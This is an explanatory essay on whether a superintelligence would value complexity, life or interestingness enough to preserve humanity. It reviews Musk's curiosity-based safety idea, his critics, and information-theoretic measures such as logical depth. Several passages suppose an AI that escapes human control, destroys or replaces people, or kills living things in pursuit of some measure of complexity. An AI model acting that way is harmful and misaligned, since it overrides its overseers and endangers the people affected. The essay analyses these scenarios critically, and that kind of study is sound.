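# Would a superintelligence value complexity, life or interestingness, and would that protect humanity?

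## The claim and the premises it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science and planning. Much of the worry about such a system is about whether humans could control it. Some people think control may matter less than it seems, because a mind that capable would come to value complexity, information, novelty or life. They think it would preserve humanity because humanity is the richest known example of those things.

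The best-known version comes from Elon Musk. In a July 2023 audio talk on Twitter about xAI, his new AI company, he said that the safest AI to build would be a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" one. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes his reason: "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." Musk guessed that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are less interesting than people. He introduced the idea as "my sort of theory" and offered little further argument at the time.

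### Musk's later versions

He has repeated the idea several times since, with important differences. In a video that circulated on X early in 2026, he offered curiosity as the best thing he could come up with for AI safety. According to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, he described humans as more interesting data points than gas, dust and asteroids, and concluded that a truth-seeking AI would preserve and extend civilization. He called this an intuition.

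Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in February 2026, when John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He tried to derive the conclusion from xAI's stated mission to understand the universe. He reasoned that nothing can understand the universe unless it exists and is curious, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last, spread and become more varied. He added that a curious AI would also want to know where humanity is heading, so it would care about carrying humanity into the future. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seem to be three separate aims. Musk replied that the first includes the other two.

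Patel then challenged the comparison with rocks by asking whether humans are also more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He said that destroying humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and would lose the information in human civilization, including the chance to see what it does next. Patel replied that the AI might make a million different varieties of robot, give them their own star systems and leave the humans on Earth. Musk did not really dispute this. He said he did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. When Patel suggested that the AI would then be keeping people around only because they are interesting, Musk said he was trying to be realistic.

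By February, Musk was proposing the AI's interest in humans as a substitute for control, which he thinks will fail. He does not offer it as a guarantee. "These things are only probabilities," he told Patel. Népszava's *Elon Musk*, a Hungarian account of an interview he gave in July 2026, notes that he had earlier put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent and did not retract the figure.

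In October 2026 Musk talked to Walter Isaacson, his biographer, in the first episode of the podcast *The Builders*. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a loose translation, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), in which Musk says that a curious AI would naturally treat human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution, far richer in information than a dead universe. Isaacson asks whether staying rich in information is then a survival strategy. Musk answers that one could infer that, and adds that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it would probably shut down the dull and stagnant processes first. The exact words are the translator's and are weak evidence of Musk's own phrasing. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*, an English report of the same episode, offers some support, since it has him answering a question about simulation with a remark about being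 "less boring". It also quotes him joking "I hope AI is nice to us", which fits a little awkwardly with the theory.

If Isaacson's inference is right, humans in the October version of the claim are protected only as long as they remain interesting. The 2023 version had no such condition, because it took humans being interesting as a fact about the solar system.

Tablet Studios released an interview with Musk on its podcast *God Coded*, hosted by Liel Leibovitz, on 1 December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026). In it, Musk appears to make a different proposal. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him in English as wanting to keep the American values of freedom of action and freedom of thought, and to "try to imbue AI with those values". In the excerpts translated into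 Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he also recalls an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, years earlier, where somebody suggested giving AI the goal of maximizing the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, with each person free to do as they like so long as they do not harm others. Musk calls this a good idea but does not claim it as his own.

This is easy to mistake for the curiosity argument in new words, but it works quite differently. An AI that maximizes human freedom has humans written into its goal. It would not matter whether people are interesting, or whether something else is more so. A curious AI gets to humans only by way of a judgement about what is worth looking at, and that judgement could go against them. (The same translation has Musk giving yet another reason for keeping people: nobody knows how robust digital intelligence will prove, and humans, who are hardy creatures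 on Earth, could serve as its last line of safety. That makes them a kind of insurance, and insurance need not be interesting either.)

### Who else is in the argument

Others have made claims like Musk's. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has spent decades on artificial curiosity, predicts that advanced AIs will be fascinated by life and by the civilization they came from. Writers on internet forums about AI risk have defended similar ideas, often with complexity or information instead of interestingness.

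The best-known critics include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would end up with strange preferences nobody chose, and that keeping happy humans around would almost certainly not be the best way to satisfy them. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's plan the same month Musk announced it. After the February interview, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called Musk's ideas about alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He also suspected that Musk had stopped minding much whether humans survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent. The transcript gives some support to this suspicion, since Musk speaks of maximizing consciousness and intelligence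 in general, but he also calls himself "very pro-human" and says he wants humans to be "along for the ride".

### Two ways of valuing something

A woman buys a bus ticket to get to a concert. The music is a final value for her, meaning she wants it for its own sake. The ticket has instrumental value, meaning she wants it because it helps her get something else. If the band came to play in her street, she would no longer need the ticket.

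An AI could value humans, complexity or life in either of these ways. Musk's February derivation is mostly instrumental. The AI's final value is understanding the universe, and humanity matters as one of the things to be understood. People would also have instrumental value as insurance. An AI whose final value was that the world should contain living, intricate things would value them even if it had no use for them. Musk, like others, moves between the two kinds of value without saying so. The difference affects how long the protection would last, since an instrumental value lasts only as long as the thing is useful.

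The other idea needed here is a convergence claim, meaning a claim that agents with different starting goals end up with the same value once they are intelligent enough. For complexity, the claim would be that an AI built to trade shares and an AI built to design drugs would both come to value complex things if they became intelligent enough.

### A prediction and a proposal

The claim that a superintelligence would find humanity interesting can be a prediction about any superintelligence, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. It can also be part of a proposal to build an AI that is curious in a way that would lead it to find humanity interesting. Musk included both in a 2023 talk. He proposed making a maximally curious AI as the safest course, but he also said that humanity is more interesting "to a superintelligence", which sounds like a prediction because he didn't specify which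 superintelligence.

The prediction and the proposal rest on different premises. The prediction depends on a convergence claim, to which a single superintelligence with other values would be a counterexample. The proposal doesn't need convergence, but it does need a developer who knows how to give a system the value and make it last, and it needs that system, rather than a rival with other values, to decide what happens. The two also have different practical implications. If the prediction were true, nobody would need to do anything, because every laboratory's superintelligence would be fond of humans, and there would be no safety reason to prefer xAI's.

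Musk's conduct fits the proposal much better. According to Huxiu's December translation, he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he feared AI slipping out of control and thought Larry Page, the Google co-founder, did not care enough whether humans survived. In February he told Patel that an AI whose makers force it to lie, or to accept axioms that contradict each other, could "go insane and do terrible things". Such an AI could still be very intelligent, so he evidently does not think intelligence alone brings the right values. And when he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, he added that he was not saying the AI would necessarily stick to its mission. He is therefore making a conditional claim about one sort of AI, which he plans to produce by training.

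The prediction still deserves separate consideration. Other people hold it, and if it were true it would be by far the more comforting of the two, because it would hold whether or not the developer was careful.

### Four premises

Whether it begins as a prediction or as a proposal, the argument needs the same four steps to get to the safety of humans:

1. The AI comes to value complexity, life or interestingness.
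2. Humans have an exceptional amount of whatever it values.
3. An agent that values this would keep humans alive and well, and would not replace them, record them or experiment on them.
4. The concern is strong enough to prevail over the AI's other goals and over its mistakes.

The prediction and the proposal differ only in premise 1, because the prediction needs intelligence itself to produce the value, while the proposal needs developers to produce it. Both face the same difficulties with the remaining premises.

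The argument needs all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them looks alone. If, for illustration, someone gives the first premise a probability of 80 percent, and each later one 80 percent assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. An AI might still spare humans for reasons unrelated to complexity, for instance if its makers got it to care about people directly, so the remaining 59 percent is not the chance of disaster.

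If premise 1 is false, a superintelligence could have computing more digits of pi as its only final value. It could know that human history is the most intricate thing in the solar system and care about that no more than a road crew cares about the fine structure of a dandelion root. Patel challenged this premise in February when he brought up physicists who did excellent science under the Soviet and Nazi regimes. They sought the truth about physics, but one would still not have wanted some of them to become more and more powerful. Musk answered that scientists stuck inside such a system need not believe in it. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why being good at physics should make anyone care about people.

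Premise 2 could fail even if the AI sincerely values life. Suppose it values the variety of species. There are hundreds of thousands of beetle species but only one living human species. Such an AI might turn farmland back into forest to protect beetles, and the people who relied on that land for food would be an obstacle to its goal.

An old-fashioned butterfly collector illustrates a problem with premise 3. He finds butterflies more interesting than almost anything else and can tell you about every one in his cabinet, but he has put a pin through each of them. In her report of the 2023 talk, Shin makes a darker comparison, with Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). In the story, a supercomputer kills everyone on Earth except five people, but it is still interested enough in humans to keep those five alive so that it can torture them.

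Premise 4 can fail without any ill will, either because the AI wants something else more or because it makes a mistake. A couple who love old trees may still cut down the oak in their garden to make room for an extension they want more. Musk's remark about the tiny number of extra robots is a reply to this first worry, since he thinks humans take up so little that removing them would gain the AI almost nothing. His reply doesn't address mistakes. Someone who wants nothing more than healthy fish in her pond can still kill them all by misjudging the dose of a water treatment.

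## What complexity, information, interestingness and life could mean

Musk has said at different times that humans are interesting, are rich in information and add variety. Defenders of similar ideas often talk about complexity or life. These are different properties, and an AI that valued one might treat people very differently from an AI that valued another. Some have exact mathematical definitions, and by two of those definitions a cloud of hot gas scores higher than a person of the same weight.

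### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, measured information by how uncertain an outcome is. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x, the Shannon entropy of the process is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, describe what the number means for a long run of n tosses: the sequences that typically turn up each have a probability close to 2^(−nH). There are therefore only about 2^(nH) of them, and someone with a good code can record a million tosses of the nine-in-ten coin in about 470,000 bits.

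Entropy is a property of a process, though, not of a single object. A novel has no Shannon entropy until somebody specifies which other books could have been in its place and how likely each was. The claim that humanity is rich in information is about one particular thing, so it needs another measure.

Andrei Kolmogorov, a Soviet mathematician, supplied one in 1965. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. One first writes the object down as a string x of zeros and ones. Then

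K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. The choice of computer makes only a limited difference, as the physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, explains, because a fixed translation program lets one computer simulate another. When he presented these ideas, a listener asked about an operating system that prints the human genome every time somebody presses "H". Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call that a simple computer, and that even there the values would shift by no more than a constant, the information content of the genome.

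No program can calculate K(x) for every x. Suppose there were one. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. The finished program might be ten thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

The practical obstacle to finding the shortest program for x is that some programs never stop. One would have to run all the short candidates and see which output x, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify in advance the ones that will run forever. Bennett concludes that one can prove a string is not random, by finding a short program for it, but cannot in general prove that it is random. A superintelligence running on computers would face the same limit. It could find better compressions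 than people do, but often it could not know that it had found the best one.

### Logical depth

Noise has about the highest Kolmogorov complexity possible for its length, because the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. Bennett therefore treated this as a measure of randomness. He wanted a measure closer to what people mean when they call something complex, so he looked at the work that must have gone into producing it.

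His measure, logical depth, is roughly the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce the object. In the version that Ay and colleagues use,

depth(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + z }

where T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes and z is a small allowance of extra bits. (They use two variants of K whose values differ only slightly, and one symbol is enough here.) The allowance is there because a program a few bits longer than the shortest might finish in a minute where the shortest takes a century, and it would be odd to call the object deep on the strength of those few bits.

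Bennett's own definition handles this with probabilities. He imagines monkeys typing random programs on a two-key keyboard and considers all the ways they could produce x. He calls x t steps deep with b bits of confidence if fewer than one in 2^b of those successes finish within t steps. If b is 20, the chance that x arose within t steps is less than one in a million, assuming the monkeys' programs fairly represent the ways it could have arisen.

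Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so an object's depth is evidence about its past. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution. An old rock may contain isotopes that show its age, but Bennett does not count it as deep, because a computer could simulate its uneventful history quickly. *Organized Complexity* (2016), a paper on the history of the universe, similarly uses depth to distinguish varied, intricate structure from randomness.

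### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd split the description of an object into its regularities and its accidents, and count only the regularities. They define an object's effective complexity as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". Sophistication, a measure from computability theory, is closely related.

To make this exact, Ay and colleagues ask what a scientist would accept as a good theory of x. A theory here is a probability distribution E over strings. It has a Kolmogorov complexity K(E), the length of the shortest program that calculates it, and an entropy H(E), which measures how much it leaves to chance. Then

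EC(x) = min { K(E) : x is typical of E, and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

The string x is typical of E if E gives it a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)), so x looks like an ordinary result of the process that E describes. The second condition requires that the combined length of the theory and the remaining randomness exceed the length of the shortest description of x by no more than a small margin, Δ. The effective complexity of x is the length of the simplest theory that meets both conditions.

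### Three strings of a million bits

Three examples are a string of a million zeros, a string of a million coin tosses, and the first million binary digits of pi. The figures here are rough because they depend a little on the computer.

| | A million zeros | A million coin tosses | A million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy of the source | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits, if the source always prints pi |
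| Kolmogorov complexity | a few hundred bits at most | about 1,000,000 bits | around a thousand bits |
| Logical depth | about a million steps | about a million steps | more, as far as anyone knows |
| Effective complexity | very small | about 20 bits plus overhead | around a thousand bits at most |

The entropy of a machine that prints the first million binary digits of pi depends on what the observer knows about it. It is zero for someone who knows that the machine prints pi, because they have no uncertainty about any digit. But an observer who only counts the digits will find about as many ones as zeros, treat the machine as a fair coin and calculate an entropy of a million bits.

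A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow. Any program needs about a million steps to print a million digits, and neither string requires much more than that. A short loop prints the zeros, and a near-shortest program for the coin tosses contains the whole string and copies it out.

Effective complexity is low for the coin tosses because a very simple theory fits them: "a million tosses of a fair coin". That theory leaves a million bits to chance, but those bits do not count towards effective complexity. The theory itself is little longer than the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. The theory "exactly this string" fits as well and leaves nothing to chance, but it is a million bits long, so the simpler theory is used instead. Ay and colleagues prove more generally that a random string of length n has an effective complexity of at most about log n.

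Pi also has low effective complexity, but for a different reason. The coin-tossing theory is no longer allowed, because it needs a million bits in total when a thousand are enough. The short theory "the digits of pi" is allowed. Effective complexity cannot exceed K(x) by more than the margin Δ, so nothing with a short program can have high effective complexity.

Pi is therefore a case where depth and effective complexity may disagree. Bennett says only that a similar string, the second million digits of pi, could be deep, since nobody has ruled out a short, fast method of computing it. A modern computer computes the first million binary digits in well under a second, so pi at this length is not very deep.

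Sebastian Benthall, who has proposed an AI objective built on logical depth, gives another example, a string that records which satisfiability problems have solutions. A satisfiability problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. With the problems listed in order, each digit of the string is 1 if the corresponding problem has a solution and 0 if it does not. A short program can produce the string by going down the list, trying every assignment for each problem, and printing the result.

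The string's depth depends on how long its digits take to compute. If the list starts with the shortest formulas, the first million are all tiny and a computer can solve them fairly quickly. If a short rule instead generates formulas with 300 variables each, there are 2^300 assignments to try for each digit, and no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst cases. Such a string would have low Kolmogorov complexity and probably enormous depth, though proving the depth would require solving some famous open problems. Bennett describes strings that are provably deep, but a program that generates one has to simulate every possible computation up to a huge time limit, so no physical machine could run it.

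Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are highest for noise. Logical depth and effective complexity are low for both noise and repetition, which matches the ordinary feeling that both are dull.

### A crystal, a gas and a living cell

The same measures apply to physical things once we write down their state. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) does this using the shortest program that specifies a system's microscopic state to a chosen resolution. Suppose a crystal, a gas and a living cell contain the same number of atoms.

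The gas has the highest Kolmogorov complexity. Its molecules have different positions and speeds, so the program has to list them more or less one by one. For a cold crystal, the program can describe one small unit, specify how many times to repeat it, and add some corrections for vibration and flaws. The cell is in between. Bennett points out that organized things contain less information than random ones of the same size, because their parts have to work together, which limits what each part can be.

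If "information" means Kolmogorov complexity, Musk's remark that human civilization is far richer in information than a dead universe is false. Describing the gas in Jupiter alone would take vastly more bits than describing all the people on Earth. An AI trying to maximize bits would have good reason to vaporize people and none to preserve them. Commenters made this objection to *Complexity based moral values*, a forum post that traces human morality to an intuitive sense of complexity. In the discussion, its author agreed that heating a person to the highest attainable temperature or throwing them into a black hole would maximize entropy.

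Musk presumably means something else by information, and logical depth suits his purpose much better. The crystal and the gas are both shallow, while the cell is deep because it carries the marks of billions of years of evolution. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) contrasts this growth of depth with heat death, the final equilibrium that 19th-century physicists predicted for any closed system. At that point the system is as disordered as it can be, and nothing more happens in it.

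*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that a highly organized object can have low depth if most of its organization is in a long description that takes little time to carry out. Much of human history seems to be like this. A different brother could easily have inherited a throne, or a language could have used a different sound for "dog", and a program would have to state such facts outright. Bennett calls such things in genomes "frozen accidents". Accidents add to Kolmogorov complexity exactly as noise does and by themselves add nothing to depth, yet they are a large part of what historians find interesting.

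Described informally, effective complexity also ranks a cell well above a gas or a crystal. Composition, temperature and volume sum up the regularities of a gas, and a repeating pattern sums up those of a crystal, but a description of how a cell works fills textbooks. Using the exact definition, however, Ay and colleagues prove that, for nearly all strings, if effective complexity rises much above the logarithm of the length, then logical depth must be astronomical. They illustrate "astronomical" with a tower of powers, n to the n to the n and so on, n levels high. No cell has had anything like that long to form, so in the plain version of the measure a cell seems to be about as simple as a random string.

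Ay and colleagues get around this by letting a scientist name certain properties of the object as important and admitting only theories that account for them, which raises the score. They also show that the threshold rises only by the length of the description of those requirements, so for anything that formed in a realistic time, the requirements can't raise the score by much more than that length. But somebody has to choose the properties. A biologist who cares about metabolism would rank the cell far above the gas. An AI that cared about something else could name other properties and get another ranking without making a mistake.

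A third candidate, mutual information, sounds much like what people have in mind. It is the number of bits saved by describing two parts of a thing together instead of separately, and it is usually large for organized things because their parts have a lot in common. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a genome, and Bennett puts their mutual information at a hundred million bits or more, while distant parts of a crystal share only a few bits. But he rejects the measure because hitting a piece of glass with a hammer quickly produces a great deal of mutual information. The fragments have matching edges, so describing them together saves many bits.

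None of this gives Musk a measurement to support his guess that the rest of the solar system is less interesting than people. The Earth probably scores higher on depth, but Bennett left open whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries, contains evidence of a nontrivial history or is much the same as it was a hundred years ago. Nobody can calculate depth in general, so something that looks like noise may turn out to be deep.

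### Interest depends on who is looking

Noughts and crosses can keep a six-year-old busy for an afternoon. Once she has worked out how to force a draw, she will probably never want to play it again. Only her knowledge of the game has changed. Its rules are the same, so its Kolmogorov complexity, depth and effective complexity are too.

Interestingness is a relation between an object and an observer's present knowledge. The measures above are mostly about the object alone, although effective complexity lets an observer in once somebody has to choose which properties matter. One can make Kolmogorov complexity relative to an observer too. If y is a record of everything the observer knows, then

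K(x | y) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p, y) = x }

is the length of the shortest program that produces x with y as free help. When y already contains x, this is close to zero, which fits the child and her game.

Measuring interestingness by K(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x given what the observer has already seen, y, doesn't work for television static. However many hours of static someone has watched, the next second is just as new, so K(x | y) stays as high as it can be. Yet nobody wants to watch static, because there is nothing in it to learn. To be interesting, a thing apparently has to be unfamiliar in a way the observer can still make some sense of. Jürgen Schmidhuber's measure of interestingness, compression progress, is meant to capture this by counting the bits an agent saves when it learns a better way to compress what it has observed.

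Two observers can disagree about the same object and both be right. *Complexity based moral values* gives the example of an encrypted copy of Shakespeare, which looks like random digits to anyone without the key. Bennett gives a purer example, in which a deep string x is combined digit by digit with a random string r of the same length, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With high probability, the result, y, is noise by any test, and so is r. Someone who has both y and r can quickly recover x, but someone who has only y would have no reason to examine it further.

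Musk's claim that humanity is much more interesting "to a superintelligence" doesn't account for what the superintelligence already knows. An AI that has read most of what people have written might know humans far better than it knows the oceans under the ice of Jupiter's moons, so it might find the oceans more interesting.

A defender can answer that people, unlike noughts and crosses, keep doing new things. Musk had this in mind when he told Patel that an AI would want to see what civilization does next. The limits on computing K also help the defender, but only a little. An AI could never prove in general that it had found every pattern in human behaviour, but the same is true of a cloud of gas. The defender needs people to keep producing patterns that the AI can find and does not yet have, which depends partly on how quickly the AI learns.

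### What counts as alive

Suppose instead that the AI values life. A reasonable working definition is that a living thing maintains itself, reproduces and belongs to a line of descent that can evolve. To maintain itself, it has to take in energy or material and use it to repair or replace its own parts. To evolve, its offspring have to inherit differences that affect how well they survive and reproduce. (A mule is sterile but obviously alive, so reproduction has to include what its cells do.)

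Bennett mentions much the same abilities. He imagines a sealed aquarium under a lamp, holding a dead mixture of chemicals. Given an enormous amount of time, the mixture will reach a state with fish and green plants. The light will then help keep it in that state, because the organisms can grow, reproduce and defend themselves against decay. But he does not want to define complexity by these abilities, because a dead body or a book has none of them and still seems complex.

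A virus meets some of the criteria for life. It evolves quickly and reproduces, though only inside a cell whose machinery it takes over. Outside a cell, it takes in no energy and repairs nothing. An AI whose definition of life requires self-maintenance would exclude viruses. An AI that counts the virus together with the infected cell might include them, and might then object to vaccines.

Fire has some of the features of life. It keeps itself going by heating the fuel beside it and drawing in fresh air, and a spark from it can start another fire across a road. But a fire that began with lightning will burn the same way in the same dry grass as one that began with a cigarette. Fires have no inherited differences for selection to act on, so they cannot evolve, and they don't count as alive if life must be able to evolve.

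A digital organism is a short program that copies itself inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competes with other copies for processor time. It reproduces and evolves in the full sense, but it is doubtful whether it maintains itself, since it depends on a machine that somebody else powers and repairs. A tapeworm also depends on its host for food and shelter, but it builds and repairs its own body. If programs could detect and repair damage to their own code, it would be hard to exclude them under the definition.

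If digital organisms count as life, an AI could create more life than the Earth has ever held by running them in data centres, without any humans. The AI might also count as alive itself, since it could maintain its own hardware and make altered copies that compete for resources. It could then satisfy a desire for the universe to contain life just by continuing to exist.

### Life, complexity and humans come apart

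An AI that valued life, logical depth or interestingness would not necessarily value people. Humans are alive, logically deep and interesting to many observers, but each of these properties also belongs to things that are not human, and sometimes the best way to get more of one property is to have less of another.

The Earth had life for billions of years before it had people. Bennett thinks his aquarium, if it were the size of the Earth, might spend most of its time alive, but the life in it would be fish and plants. An AI that valued only life would be satisfied with that, even without people.

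Complexity doesn't require life. In the discussion of Bennett's talk, somebody asked how complex a system is after the bacteria in it have died. He answered that it is probably still pretty deep immediately afterwards, and becomes shallow only when the bacteria have decayed into water, carbon dioxide and so on. An AI that valued only depth would therefore lose very little by killing every living thing and freezing the remains.

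Bennett also told his audience that he had found the pull-tab of a beer can on the ground outside their hotel. The tab is worthless, but it is hard to explain without the evolution of life and a civilization that makes beer cans, so he thought it had probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as that civilization. When asked how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, he said, "The Alhambra is deeper, but maybe not much." If he is right, an AI could preserve most of the depth of human civilization by keeping a box of litter.

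The number of people might not matter much either. Bennett observes that one bacterium seems far more complex than none, while a bottle full of its descendants seems only slightly more complex than one. The comparison is inexact because people differ from each other more than bacteria do. Still, an AI that judged humanity this way would see a big difference between no people and a small town, and a much smaller one between the town and eight billion people.

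The best reply to all this is in *Complexity based moral values*, which suggests that people already care about complexity when they care about each other. Pleasure seems worth having to them when it comes from a rich experience but worthless when it comes from a wire and a battery, and many are more reluctant to eat animals with more complex behaviour. An AI that cared about the right sort of complexity might therefore care about roughly the same things as humans.

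One commenter answers that humans do value complex things, but that the complexity results from what they value rather than causing them to value it. Another points out that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen to be complex. This seems right, since a woman who loves her brother would not trade him for a stranger of equal logical depth. If an illness left him with a much simpler mind, she would not usually conclude that he mattered less.

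## Whether reasoning would lead an AI to value complexity or life for its own sake

For every superintelligence to value complexity or life, something about being intelligent must produce that value in agents that did not start with it. People have proposed three main explanations of how this could happen. The first is that a superintelligence would work out what is morally right and do it. The second is that recognizing value is part of being intelligent. The third is that complexity has grown over the history of the universe, and that an intelligent agent would therefore support that growth.

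All three are about final value, not about what an AI might find useful.

### Petersen's argument from learning

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, makes a careful case that a superintelligence would find its own way to ethics. Petersen, a philosopher, describes himself as playing devil's advocate. In outline, he argues:

1. Nobody can program a complex goal in full beforehand, so a superintelligence with a complex goal must learn it.
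2. Learning a final goal means reasoning about it, by looking for the version that fits best with the agent's beliefs and its other goals.
3. An agent that reasons like this will find no sharp line between its own goals and those of its makers, or between its makers' goals and everybody else's.
4. Making everybody's goals fit together, and acting on the result, is more or less what ethical reasoning is.
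5. A superintelligence with a complex goal will therefore probably be ethical.

Petersen's main example is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. This goal leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold any paper. He also asks whether a clip still counts if nobody is left to use it. If a clip must have some chance of being useful to count, the AI has a reason to leave people in the world.

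Petersen traces a difficulty with the second premise to the philosopher David Hume. To learn is to correct oneself by some standard. If the AI corrects its final goal by a standard, then that standard was its real final goal. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can correct its final goals by coherence, meaning how well all its goals and beliefs fit together, without coherence itself being a goal. He thinks people do this all the time. When Scrooge comes to value warm cheer over money, one can describe him as getting a new final goal or as finding a better means to happiness, and Petersen sees no sharp line between the two.

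He finds the same kind of reasoning in a design that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed. The AI keeps several guesses about what it ought to want, gives each a probability and averages over them. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that only usable paperclips count and a 30 percent chance that anything clip-shaped does. A usable clip is then worth 1 and a useless one 0.3. As the AI learns more about the world, it revises the probabilities, which changes its goal.

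Petersen's argument for the third premise starts with copying. Because software can duplicate itself, there may be no fact about whether the program that finishes a job tomorrow is the one that planned it today or a descendant of it. An agent that wants its goals to last therefore has to care what all its successors want. Petersen then argues that the AI is itself a successor of its designers, who had something in mind when they asked for paperclips and whose goals grew out of other people's. Even if the designer was a mad scientist, the AI would see that she belongs to a much larger web of human purposes.

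Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors to its predecessors. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to make its successors want what it wants, but that gives it no reason to want what its predecessors wanted. A couple may have a daughter in the hope that she will take over the farm, and she can know this and still become a dentist. Petersen can reply that an AI still unsure of its goal should treat its makers' intentions as evidence of what the goal is. That works if the AI is trying to find out what its makers meant, but someone has to build it to do that. Petersen admits it is a mystery how to specify the standard for this kind of learning. His argument therefore supports the proposal to build an AI with good values more than it supports the prediction that every superintelligence will have them.

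He also makes an exception for simple goals. A company could specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that nothing was left to learn. If such a goal were enough to drive a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

### The superwisdom thesis

Complexity plays no part in Petersen's argument, but it is central to *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, which treats wisdom as part of what intelligence is:

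1. Some things are valuable whatever anybody thinks of them, namely those that create, sustain or enhance complex systems whose parts work together.
2. An AI that can keep improving itself must be able to recognize better and worse arrangements of every kind, including ethical ones.
3. Such an AI cannot knowingly keep a goal that conflicts with what it recognizes as better, because that would be incoherent.
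4. Humans and the rest of life on Earth have this objective value.
5. The AI will therefore preserve them.

Much of the essay's support for the first premise comes from geometry. A sphere holds the most volume for its surface area, and hexagonal cells divide a flat area with the least wall. The essay says hexagonal cells use 15 percent less wall than square ones, but the saving is about 7 percent. Any mind that can do the mathematics will agree about spheres and hexagons. The essay then argues that a mind has one system for recognizing patterns, so the system that detects good design in a honeycomb will also detect it in a moral decision.

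The essay also uses the sphere to explain why recognizing something should make an AI want it. It argues that anyone who sees that a sphere has the most volume for its surface area already sees that other shapes are worse. But other shapes are worse only for some purposes, so everyone can agree on the geometry and still want different shapes. Lungs, for example, work because their folded surface is very large for their volume, and an animal with spherical lungs would suffocate.

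The essay's better point is that an AI that can examine its own thinking may notice that its goal is arbitrary and consider this a defect to repair. But if "arbitrary" means that the AI has no further reason for wanting something, every final goal is arbitrary, because final goals are wanted for their own sake. A final goal of complexity would be as arbitrary as a final goal of making paperclips.

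An agent can also recognize that a thing is excellent and destroy it anyway without contradicting itself. A safecracker may understand how well a lock works and admire it more than its owner ever did, and still drill through it because he wants what is behind it.

The essay allows that people could build "superhuman" systems that seek domination and have no sense of value. It doesn't count them as genuine superintelligences, and it predicts that any that keep improving themselves will become wise. But self-improvement only requires an AI to judge which changes would help it get what it wants. An AI built to make paperclips can recognize clumsy code because that code makes fewer paperclips. And a system that can out-plan people would be just as dangerous to them if it didn't count as a genuine superintelligence.

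### The argument from cosmic history

The third argument appeals to something much larger than any one mind:

1. Complexity has grown over the history of the universe, from atoms to cells, brains and civilizations.
2. This growth is good, and an agent ought to help it along.
3. A superintelligence would understand this and act on it.
4. It would therefore value complexity and its growth for their own sake.

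In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye (2019) describe biological and technological evolution, and the cosmos as a whole, as producing richer and richer structures. They propose organized complexity, measured by logical depth, as an intrinsic value that any agent could adopt, whether a person, a robot, a piece of software or an extraterrestrial. They say agents who adopt it should preserve and increase organized complexity, and promote whatever else does so.

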